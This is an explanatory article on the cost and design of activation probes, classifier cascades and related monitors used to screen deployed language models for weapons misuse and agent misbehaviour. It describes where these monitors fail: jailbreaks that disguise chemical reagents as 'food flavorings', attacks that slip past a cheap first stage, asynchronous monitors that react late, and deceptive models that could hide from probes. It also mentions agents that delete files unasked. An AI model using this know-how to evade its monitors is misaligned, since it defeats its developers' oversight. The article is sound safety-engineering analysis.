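# The economics of always-on internal monitoring in deployed language model services

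## What is always-on internal monitoring, and what are the alternatives?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run large language models on their own computers and sell access to them through chat applications and programming interfaces that other firms build products on. Some users want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some models also work as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages with little supervision, and occasionally they do something nobody asked for. The companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and stay within their instructions, but this training sometimes fails, so they also monitor the models while customers use them.

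In most monitoring, a second program reads what the user wrote, what the model wrote, or both. Internal monitoring uses the numbers that the model computes while producing its text, and it is "always on" when it covers every request while the model is working. Large AI companies now run internal monitors in production. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of how stable these monitors are, attributes their appeal to low cost, since the model computes those numbers anyway.

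### One request, from prompt to response

Before a model can process a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through the model's layers, a series of processing steps that often number several dozen. Each layer computes a new list for each token, typically thousands of numbers long, and these new lists are called activations.

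*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes two phases of inference. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the response. In the second, decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as input for the next step. A 500-token prompt with a 200-token response therefore takes one large pass and 199 small ones. If the model has 40 layers, the request produces about 28,000 activation vectors.

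Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text at every step, the service keeps two vectors in memory for each token at each layer, a "key" and a "value". This store, called the key-value cache, is widely used (*AlignedServe*, 2026). It also helps between turns of a conversation, because the service can reuse the stored history and process only the new message (*Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage*, 2026).

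Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a model's activations as normally "used, then discarded". An internal monitor has to read them before the service discards them, so it must run inside the software that serves the model or right beside it. Only someone who controls that software can install such a monitor.

### What a probe computes

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score, for example for harmful content. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in the activation vector and one constant:

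score = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The expression w · x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1.

In a made-up example, a probe has weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −1. For a token with activation x = (3, 1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 4.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 4. Adding b gives 3, and the sigmoid of 3 gives a score of about 0.95. For another token with x = (0.2, 1, 0.5), the sum including b is 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.2, and the score is about 0.23.

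Engineers collect labelled texts, run them through the language model, record the activations, and use an optimisation procedure to find the w and b that produce scores closest to the labels. This leaves the language model itself unchanged. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an early Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to extract information about building biological weapons.

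A probe gives one score per token, so the scores must be combined to give one for the whole request. A plain average works badly on long inputs because the low scores from harmless text outweigh the high scores from a short dangerous passage. One remedy in that study is a moving average. Starting from zero, the running value at each token becomes half the new score plus half the old running value, and the highest value reached is the score for the whole input. A sustained signal therefore counts for more than an isolated spike. Scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 reach about 0.69, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 peak at 0.475.

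Production probes are somewhat larger than this, but still tiny next to the models they monitor. Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), applies a linear probe to the activations of all layers, joined into one long vector. Google DeepMind's probes, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), read a single layer from the middle of the model but pass its activations through a small neural network, which also learns how much weight to give each token.

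### From a score to an action

A token raises a flag when its score passes a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the first token in the example above would raise a flag and the second would not. The company decides how to respond to a flag.

The mildest response is to log the monitor's verdict. In a shadow deployment, a company runs the monitor on real traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic tested its current system this way on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its models.

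A flag can also interrupt the response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes probes that OpenAI calls "activation classifiers" and uses for higher-risk cases. When they fire, the service stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms harm, the service blocks the response; otherwise the text resumes. The equivalent for an agent is to pause or end the session before the agent's next action.

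OpenAI's design is a cascade because it has a second check. In a cascade, a cheap monitor covers everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The share it passes on is called the escalation rate. Designs differ in how much they rely on the cheap monitor. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. They accept its verdict of "harmless" below the lower threshold and "harmful" above the upper one, and send only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Anthropic uses one threshold and then averages the scores of the probe and the second classifier, with slightly more weight on the probe.

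A cascade makes false alarms cheaper. If the first stage wrongly flags a harmless request, the company pays for a second check and the user usually still gets an answer. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets past the cheap first stage never faces the stronger second one.

### Monitors that read text

An output classifier is a separate model that classifies the text of a response as harmful or harmless. It is usually a smaller language model the company has trained for this one task. It can run while the response is still streaming, but it must wait for each piece of text and process it in a separate pass, whereas a probe's score comes from the pass the main model is already making.

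A classifier that reads only the response can miss harmful content if the prompt tells the model to disguise it. Attackers testing Anthropic's first system told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the response appeared to be about cooking. An exchange classifier avoids this problem by judging the response together with the prompt. Anthropic's version first assesses the prompt, then reads the response in batches of tokens as the model produces them, using a cache to avoid reprocessing the conversation for every batch.

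A prompted monitor is a general language model that needs no special training. The company gives it an instruction, such as "decide whether this conversation seeks help with a cyberattack", followed by the conversation. It is quick to set up, and the company can change the policy by rewriting the instruction. But Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service. The distinction between prompted monitors and trained classifiers is no longer sharp. The second stage of OpenAI's misuse monitor, for example, is a language model that OpenAI trained specially to reason about which category of a threat taxonomy a response falls into.

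With a sampled check, the company reviews a randomly chosen share of its traffic, usually after the responses have gone out. The reviewer may be a prompted monitor, a person, or one after the other. A 1% sample costs about a hundredth as much as a full review, but it has only a 1% chance of including any given harmful response. Samples are therefore better suited to measuring how often something happens than to stopping individual cases. In a similar test of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, OpenAI took 50,319 tasks from its internal coding traffic, simulated the new model's work on them, and labelled the results. It found serious misbehaviour in 42 cases, against 66 for the previous model, which is enough to compare the two models.

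| Monitor | What it reads | When it reads | Share of traffic | Can it stop a response in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations for the prompt, the response or both | While the model processes each token | All | Yes |
| Output classifier | Text of the response | During streaming, slightly behind the model | All, or the escalated part | Yes, though some text may already be out |
| Exchange classifier | Text of prompt and response together | Prompt first, then the response in batches | All, or the escalated part | Yes, with the same reservation |
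| Prompted monitor | Text of the conversation, and for agents the actions and written reasoning | Alongside the model or afterwards | Any share; cost sets the limit | Only if the response waits for the verdict; it may stop an agent's later actions |
| Sampled check | Usually the full text of the chosen cases | Usually afterwards | A small random share | No |

The usual arrangements are to run a probe on prompts alone, as Google DeepMind did in its study, or to hold back a whole response until a slow monitor has finished.

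### Misuse and misbehaviour

Monitoring serves two purposes, detecting misuse and detecting misalignment, which call for different evidence. Google DeepMind (2025) lists them as separate areas of risk. In misuse, a person tries to get harmful help from the model. The evidence is often in the prompt and the harm is in the text of the response, so a monitor is useful if it fires before the user has read the dangerous part. In misalignment, the model itself acts outside what its user or developer intended. The user may have asked for something innocent, and the harm comes from an action, such as deleting files or sending data to the wrong place.

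OpenAI uses separate systems to monitor for misuse and misalignment. The misuse monitor covers biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, and uses activation classifiers in its first stage. The misalignment monitor reads an agent's written reasoning, its actions and the rest of the conversation. It runs asynchronously, so the agent keeps working while the monitor reads, and OpenAI concedes that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. Its ability to intervene also depends on the product. Some requests reach OpenAI through an interface that keeps no record linking one request to the next. The monitor still checks these requests and can alert the customer, but it cannot combine them into one trajectory or pause the conversation automatically.

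The published work on production probes concerns misuse related to weapons at Anthropic and cyberattacks at Google. Researchers have also trained probes to detect deception by a model, but results on misuse don't establish how well probes detect deception, which has to be measured separately.

### Errors and costs

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers both rates, so a company cannot set them independently.

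Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags false. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which a hundred are harmful, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve flags are false. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 10,000 harmless requests, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

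Developers build this into their tests. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they gave errors on ordinary harmless traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. They gave false alarms less weight than missed attacks when the traffic was a harmless security question that resembled an attack, such as a request to explain a famous breach.

A monitor has a variable cost, which grows with traffic, and a fixed cost. The variable cost is for the computation needed to run a probe or classifier on every request and to recheck whatever that first stage escalates. In a two-stage cascade, the average computation per request is the first stage's computation plus the escalation rate times the second stage's. The fixed cost covers collecting labelled examples, training the monitor and building the software that extracts activations from a running model. A fixed cost of $1 million comes to a hundredth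 of a cent per request over ten billion requests, and ten cents per request over ten million.

Probes shift spending towards fixed costs, some of which recur because a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model for this reason, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines what happens when a developer keeps an old probe after updating the model. A company can more easily carry over a classifier that reads text, since it doesn't depend on the model's internals, but the company pays for a separate model's computation every time that classifier runs.

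## How much computation does reading activations add?

A linear probe adds very little computation. On a model with 27 billion parameters, it adds about 0.001% to the multiplications and additions the model already performs. Other internal methods require far more computation, and one processes the whole conversation a second time.

### The cost per token

A model's width, d, is the length of each activation vector. A probe that reads one layer does d multiplications and d − 1 additions to compute w · x, then one more addition for the constant b, for a total of 2d operations per token. A probe that reads all L layers works on a vector L times as long, so it needs 2Ld operations per token.

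A separate classifier is a language model. For each token, it multiplies nearly every parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a classifier with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. This estimate leaves out part of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. That part grows with the length of the text, and including it would widen the gap in computation between the classifier and the probe.

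Cunningham, Wei and colleagues work through an example with Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published. The monitored model is the 27-billion-parameter version, which they describe as having 46 layers and a width of 4,096. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. The 4-billion-parameter version, used as a separate classifier, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

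These dimensions don't match the published Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, according to *Gemma explained*, a Google guide to the architecture (Ji, 2025), and a copy of the model's configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The paper's figures look more like those of the previous generation. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers and a width of 4,608, according to *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2024), and 4,096 is the width of an intermediate step inside its attention layers. The more recent Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers and a width of 5,376, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*.

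| Dimensions used | Layers (L) | Width (d) | Probe operations per token (2Ld) | How many times cheaper than a 4-billion-parameter classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' example | 46 | 4,096 | 377,000 | 21,000 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 4,608 | 424,000 | 19,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 667,000 | 12,000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | 5,376 | 645,000 | 12,000 |

The correction raises the probe's cost by 77% but doesn't change the conclusion, since the probe remains about 12,000 times cheaper than the classifier.

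Compute overhead is the computation a monitor adds, as a percentage of the computation used by the model it protects. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe's overhead is 0.0012% and the classifier's is about 15%. For a request with a 500-token prompt and a 200-token response, the model performs about 38 trillion operations, the classifier 5.6 trillion and the probe 467 million.

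The gap is so large because each layer of the model has far more weights than the probe uses to read it. Each layer of Gemma 3 27B contains about 413 million weights and performs about 826 million operations per token. For each layer it reads, the probe adds 5,376 weights and 10,752 operations. If a developer doubles a model's width and keeps its proportions, the matrices in each layer become four times as large, while the number of probe weights per layer only doubles. Probes therefore add proportionally less computation as models get wider.

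Google's probes read a single layer but run a small neural network on it, so 2Ld doesn't apply. Kramár and colleagues still get a similar ratio, estimating that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a Gemini model classify the same prompts.

The added computation is small enough that a developer has little reason to reduce it by reading fewer layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested probes on different numbers of layers against about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe that read every layer let the fewest through, about 1.4%.

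### Scoring a stream of tokens

A service that monitors responses as they stream needs an up-to-date score after every token. If the probe reprocessed all earlier tokens each time, its total computation would grow with the square of the text's length. Both companies avoid this by keeping a short running record and discarding the activations.

The moving average that Anthropic uses requires storing one number per conversation, the latest average. In training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average over a sliding window of 16 tokens, which in production would mean storing the last 16 scores for every open conversation. They switch to the moving average at deployment because it is more convenient. A separate classifier requires much more storage because it needs its own key-value cache for each conversation.

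Google's attention probes look harder to update, because the weight of each token depends on all the others. For token j, such a probe computes a value v_j, which measures how harmful the token looks, and a score s_j, which determines how much the token counts. After n tokens the output is a weighted average:

A_n = (e^(s_1) v_1 + … + e^(s_n) v_n) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

Each new token enlarges the denominator and so changes the share of every earlier token. But it shrinks all the earlier shares by the same factor, so the old average still contains everything the probe needs to know about them. Kramár and colleagues use this to derive a running update. If Z_n is the denominator after n tokens, then:

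Z_(n+1) = Z_n + e^(s_(n+1))

β = e^(s_(n+1)) / Z_(n+1)

A_(n+1) = A_n + β (v_(n+1) − A_n)

Suppose three tokens have weights e^s of 1, 1 and 6 and values of −2, 0 and 3. After the first token, Z is 1 and A is −2. The second raises Z to 2, so β is 0.5 and A moves halfway from −2 to 0, which gives −1. The third raises Z to 8, so β is 0.75 and A moves three quarters of the way from −1 to 3, which gives 2. The full formula also gives (−2 + 0 + 18) / 8 = 2.

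For each of the probe's attention heads, which are parallel copies with different weights, the service stores two numbers, A and the logarithm of Z, because Z could grow too large for the computer's number format. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests has ten heads and takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, so the service also has to store the scores in the current window and the highest average so far. The work per token still stays constant however long the conversation gets. The method doesn't work for probes that stack several layers of attention, because these would have to revisit earlier tokens.

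### What reused computation can replace

A monitor that adds little computation is only useful if it detects about as much as one that adds more. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared monitors that reuse the main model's computation with separate classifiers of four sizes. All came from the Claude 3 Sonnet family and had to recognise attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The team studied only prompts, which account for most of the tokens a service processes. A prompt classifier also reads the same text as the main model, which makes it easy to share computation.

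The study covered three kinds of probe. One averages activations over the whole prompt, and another uses a moving average of them. The third, the suffix probe, appends a question to the prompt about whether the dialogue contains harmful biological information. It then reads the activations at the last token, where the model has had to gather the information relevant to the question.

The team also retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier. The service runs the original model unchanged and also sends the activations entering its final layer through the copy, which outputs "harmful" or "not" in response to the question in the same suffix.

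The team tested the monitors on about 4,000 dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways and 2,500 prompts from people who had broken through an earlier Claude model's defences. They compared the share of prompts each monitor caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving extra weight to the lower rates.

| Monitor | Compute overhead | Detection in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, extra small | 0.6% | Better than the plain-average probe |
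| Separate classifier, small | 2% | Slightly below the moving-average and suffix probes |
| Separate classifier, medium | 9% | Slightly above the moving-average and suffix probes |
| Separate classifier, large | 25% | About equal to one retrained layer |
| Probe, plain average | 0.1%* | Below the extra-small classifier |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1%* | Between the small and medium classifiers |
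| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the small and medium classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | About equal to the large classifier |

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues state that the starred figures are only illustrative, because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model's architecture. The 0.1% for a probe is about 80 times the 2Ld estimate for Gemma 3 27B, so it is probably a generous round number. The 4.25% would fit 3% for the suffix plus 1.25% for running one layer of an 80-layer model, though Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown.

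The relative overhead of a suffix also depends on how long the prompts are. A suffix of 120 tokens adds 3% to a prompt of 4,000 tokens but 24% to one of 500. The overhead would therefore be much higher than in the table for a service that receives many short questions, and lower for a coding assistant that reads whole files.

Even with the generous figure, the moving-average probe does slightly better than the small classifier while using a twentieth of the computation. The retrained layer is the better choice for a company that wants more detection and can accept an overhead of a few per cent. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from the large model's existing representations. This explanation is supported by how the partly retrained models compared with separately trained classifiers that performed equally well in the main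 test. The partly retrained models made larger errors on data like their training set but made up the difference on unfamiliar attacks.

Two features of the comparison favour the reused monitors. The attackers had been working against other Claude models and didn't know about the probes, so they hadn't tried to defeat them. The team also trained the small classifiers on amounts of data proportional to their size, whereas a company planning to run one on all its traffic would train it for longer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could shift the comparison back in favour of small classifiers.

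Anthropic later narrowed the gap further with better training methods and a probe that reads all layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that missed fewer recorded attacks than a separate classifier a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost matched one built from Haiku 4.5 itself. But the probe raised more false alarms than either classifier on harmless scientific questions.

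### Internal methods that cost more

Plain probes can only find information that is already present in the model's activations in a simple form. Several methods use more computation to get around this limit, and the amount varies between methods by a factor of thousands.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared two monitoring methods at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were finding harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, recognising wrong answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

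A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as a topic or a tone, which would make the list easier for a probe to use than the raw activations. OpenAI's autoencoder has about 512,000 features, of which 64 are active for a typical token. The monitor takes each feature's highest value in the passage and feeds these values to a linear probe.

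OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's width, but for a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, computing every feature would take 2 × 5,376 × 512,000 operations, or about 5.5 billion per token. That is a tenth of the model's own computation. But the best probes used only about 1,000 features, and computing just those takes about 11 million operations per token, an overhead of 0.02%.

This saving is possible because Tillman and Mossing changed how the autoencoder selects features for monitoring. During training, it keeps the 64 largest features for each token, which requires computing all of them. For monitoring, they replaced that rule with a fixed threshold, so the service can compute each feature independently. Most of the computation then goes into training the autoencoder, for which OpenAI used 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations.

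OpenAI's prompted probing resembles Anthropic's suffix probe. The service asks the model whether a passage contains, for example, violence, and a probe reads the activations at the end of the question. OpenAI's version needs much more computation because it first rewrites the conversation as plain text inside a new prompt, so the model has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic's suffix continues from the prompt that the model has already processed.

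The position of the question also affects how much computation the model needs. If the question comes before the passage, the model must make a complete pass for every category of harm. If it comes only afterwards, the model can process the passage once for all categories and add only a short suffix for each. For a 700-token conversation with five categories and 40 tokens of instructions per category, the model processes about 3,700 additional tokens (roughly 530% overhead) when the questions come first and 900 (roughly 130%) when they come last. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the questions last detected almost as much.

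This additional work helped mainly when labelled examples were scarce. Prompted probes needed the fewest examples and performed well when the test data differed from the training data. With plenty of examples, autoencoder probes performed about as well, although they did poorly when trained on English and tested on other languages. Combining the two methods did not improve results substantially. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probes when a company can spare extra computation on each request, autoencoder probes when it can spare extra computation for training instead, and plain probes when it can spare neither.

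A company that monitors all its traffic for a few known harms has good reason to collect more labels, because it pays for them once but would pay for prompted probing on every request. It could also use a separate, much smaller moderation model. Tillman and Mossing mention that one trained on a larger dataset matched or slightly exceeded their best methods. They also warn that, when the target is misbehaviour by the model itself, the monitoring question could signal a deceptive model to hide it, whereas a plain probe gives no such signal.

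The third approach adjusts the amount of computation to the difficulty of each case. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and add terms that capture how entries of the activation vector act together, first in pairs, then in groups of three, and so on up to groups of five. After each term, the monitor stops if its score is clearly high or clearly low, and otherwise computes the next term.

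A full set of weights for all pairs in a vector of 5,376 entries would contain about 29 million numbers, and for groups of three about 155 billion. Oldfield and colleagues therefore approximate each term with 64 lists of weights. The term for groups of size k is then a sum over these lists:

λ_1 (z · u_1)^k + … + λ_64 (z · u_64)^k

Here z is the activation vector averaged over the prompt, each u is a list of weights, and each λ sets how much that list counts. On Gemma 3 27B, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters. The full version has about 1.38 million and performs about as many multiply-and-add steps, or 2.8 million operations if multiplications and additions are counted separately, as in 2Ld.

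Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested their monitors on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. They measured F1, a score that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. On one layer of Gemma 3 27B, F1 rose from 86.9 for the linear probe to 88.5 for the full version, and accuracy on some kinds of harm rose by almost ten percentage points. When the monitor stopped early on easy cases, it often did as well as the full version while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

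The improvement in detection is useful, but stopping early saves very little computation, since running the full version on every token would add only about 0.005% overhead on Gemma 3 27B. A company could therefore compute all five terms every time. Stopping early saves a significant amount of money when the next step is a language model, as in a cascade.

### When moving data costs more than arithmetic

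All these figures count operations, which predict running time well only when the processor spends most of its time on arithmetic. Often it is waiting for data. A modern data-centre chip can perform a hundred or more operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. A linear probe performs two operations per activation number, and each number takes up two bytes in the common 16-bit format. The probe therefore performs one operation per byte, so fetching the activations from memory takes far longer than the arithmetic.

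In a rough estimate for Gemma 3 27B, the model's weights take up about 54 gigabytes, and the chips have to read all of them for each step of text generation. Services process many requests together, so in a batch of 64, one reading of the weights produces 64 tokens, one for each request. The probe has to read each request's activations separately, and these take up 0.67 megabytes per token across all layers. For the batch that comes to 43 megabytes, or 0.08% of the 54 gigabytes. This overhead is small, but it is about 65 times what counting operations would give, and it rises with the size of the batch.

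Engineers can avoid much of this memory traffic. A probe on all layers computes its score by adding one contribution per layer, so the software can compute each contribution while that layer's activations are still in the chip's fast memory and keep only the running total. But this requires changing the code that runs the model, and the chip takes a fixed amount of time to start each calculation, however small.

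Sending activations to another machine adds much more overhead than reading them where the model runs. For a 700-token request, the activations from all layers of Gemma 3 27B come to about 467 megabytes, while the text takes up a few kilobytes. A text classifier is therefore much easier to run on a separate machine than a probe that reads all layers.

Probes with the same number of parameters can run at different speeds. Oldfield and colleagues timed their monitors against small neural networks of equal size. The neural networks were faster with small batches. With medium and large batches, the two were equally fast in 16-bit format, and the monitors were faster in 32-bit format. These tests compared one kind of probe with another, so they don't measure how much either would slow down a busy service.

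Google ran into the same bottleneck in training. Kramár and colleagues wanted to train attention probes on prompts of up to a million tokens, but the activations didn't fit in their chips' memory, so the software had to keep swapping them in and out. This made training cost 22 times as much as it did with short prompts. Google avoided most of this expense by designing probes that can be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

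## What do output classifiers cost, and how much does a probe in front of them save?

A probe costs almost nothing to run, so the cost of a cascade that starts with one depends mainly on how expensive the second stage is and how often it runs. Anthropic has published relative costs for four successive systems. Only the last has a probe, so comparing it with the earlier ones gives a rough estimate of how much the probe saves.

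### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a pair of text classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the response as the model produces it and stops the text once the classifier's score passes a threshold. The team used a language model to generate training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

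The prototype used two classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were protecting. They were set to catch as much as possible and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The next version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an expanded list of permitted content and new thresholds. It refused over 95% of synthetic attempts to extract information about chemical weapons, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

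The refusal figure is uncertain because it amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic described the increase in its announcement as not statistically significant. The figure also applies only to chemical weapons. When the team used the same method with a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

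The 23.7% is an estimate from list prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and multiplied the average token counts, 19,323 for the prompt and 607 for the response, by Anthropic's prices for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the average exchange cost 6.7 cents. Claude 3.5 Haiku cost $0.80 per million input tokens. A classifier reads both the prompt and the response as input, so classifying the average exchange with Haiku cost 1.6 cents. That is 23.8% of the cost of the exchange itself, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

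The same calculation gives 89% for classifiers as large as the prototype's and almost exactly 100% for two prompted Sonnet monitors that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

The overhead also depends on how much of the exchange is response. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, but a classifier reads both at the input price, so the overhead falls as the response's share grows. With a 500-token prompt and a 200-token response, it falls from 23.8% to about 12.5%.

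Sharma and colleagues considered these costs acceptable for deployment. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote that the overhead and the refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Smaller classifiers would have saved money, but Sharma and colleagues had tested five sizes and found that larger ones consistently caught more. The classifiers Anthropic put into production in May 2025 were smaller than the ones outside testers had attacked in a public challenge, and Anthropic had set a lower target for false alarms, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic warned that the production system might therefore be less robust than the test results implied.

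### Four systems compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems on cost, refusals and resistance to attack. Anthropic paid outside testers to look for ways to get forbidden answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the paper, a method counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

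| System | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious failures found | Test queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

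The "previous generation" here is a newer implementation of the 2025 design. Its prompt classifier is based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a smaller internal model classifies the responses.

Anthropic first replaced its separate prompt and response classifiers with a single exchange classifier, because testers had found weaknesses that came from judging the two separately. The rate of serious failures fell by half, but the cost rose by 50% because a Haiku-sized model now processed the responses as well as the prompts.

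Next, Anthropic built a cascade of two text classifiers. The first, about a third the size of the second, reads every exchange and passes about 10% to the second. The second is based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, and Anthropic also improved the efficiency of the software that runs the classifiers. Together these changes cut the cost by a factor of 5.4 without changing the failure rate. However, experts outside the bounty programme found methods it had missed that worked across all the test questions, although this took them substantial effort and automated tools.

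In the last step, Anthropic replaced the small text classifier with a linear probe. For escalated exchanges, the final system averages the probe's score with that of the remaining text classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that this average caught more recorded attacks than either score alone. The probe's scores differed more from the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores differed from each other, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. Testers found one serious failure in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

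That last result is encouraging but doesn't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break. If the previous generation and the final system were equally vulnerable, the final system would still have one failure or none about 15% of the time by chance. There is stronger evidence that reading prompts and responses together makes a system harder to break. The three systems that do so had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Chance alone would produce so few failures less than 5% of the time. This comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed four of the eight questions and the rewards for testers along the way. It is safest to conclude that the cost fell steeply with no sign of weaker protection.

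Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that compares it with the 0.38% rate from early 2025. Compared with the newer implementation of the same design, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it, though Anthropic measured them on different models and at different times, so the difference may come from the traffic.

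### A month of shadow deployment

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the final system on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

Out of a million exchanges, the second stage would therefore read 55,000, flag 500 and clear the rest. If Anthropic had let the probe refuse user requests by itself at the same threshold, it would have refused one in eighteen.

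A shadow deployment measures escalation and refusals on ordinary traffic well, but it can't measure how people react to being blocked. Some would rephrase and try again, and those attempts would probably go to the second stage more often than average. The 0.05% refusal rate also includes any requests that were harmful, so the rate of false alarms is slightly lower.

### Checking the savings

The average cost of a two-stage cascade is

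cost = c1 + f · c2

where c1 and c2 are the costs of running the first and second stages on one exchange and f is the escalation rate.

In the cascade with two text classifiers, the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total cost of 27.8, which is 21.4, and the second stage accounts for the remaining 6.4. If the second stage reads 10% of the traffic, using it to read all the traffic would cost 64. The sizes of the two classifiers support this estimate, because the first is about a third as large as the second, and a third of 64 is 21.3.

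The final system runs a second stage of the same size on 5.5% of the traffic. Since 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, that stage accounts for the entire published cost, leaving none for the probe.

| Arrangement | First stage (c1) | Escalated (f) | Second stage (c2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger text classifier on everything | none | 100% | 64 | 64 |
| Small text classifier first | 21.4 | 10% | 64 | 27.8 |
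| Probe first | about 0 | 5.5% | 64 | 3.5 |

The numbers fit so closely that Anthropic probably calculated the costs from model sizes and escalation rates instead of measuring them. One published figure fits less well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the newer second-stage classifier alone cut the exchange classifier's cost by a factor of three, which would put c2 at 50 instead of 64 and the final system's cost at about 2.8. Several inputs are rounded, and either value of c2 leads to the same conclusion.

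Setting the probe's cost to zero is a reasonable approximation. If 100 on this scale equals 23.7% of the cost of serving the model, a probe with the 0.0012% overhead calculated for Gemma 3 27B would cost 0.005. Even at the 0.08% estimated for fetching every layer's activations from memory, it would cost about 0.3.

Replacing the small text classifier with a probe saves 24.3. Of this, 21.4 comes from no longer running the small classifier on every exchange, and only 2.9 from escalating less often. A text classifier in the first position sets a minimum cost, because it runs on every exchange even if it escalates nothing. A probe would have to escalate 43% of traffic before the cascade cost as much as the one with two text classifiers.

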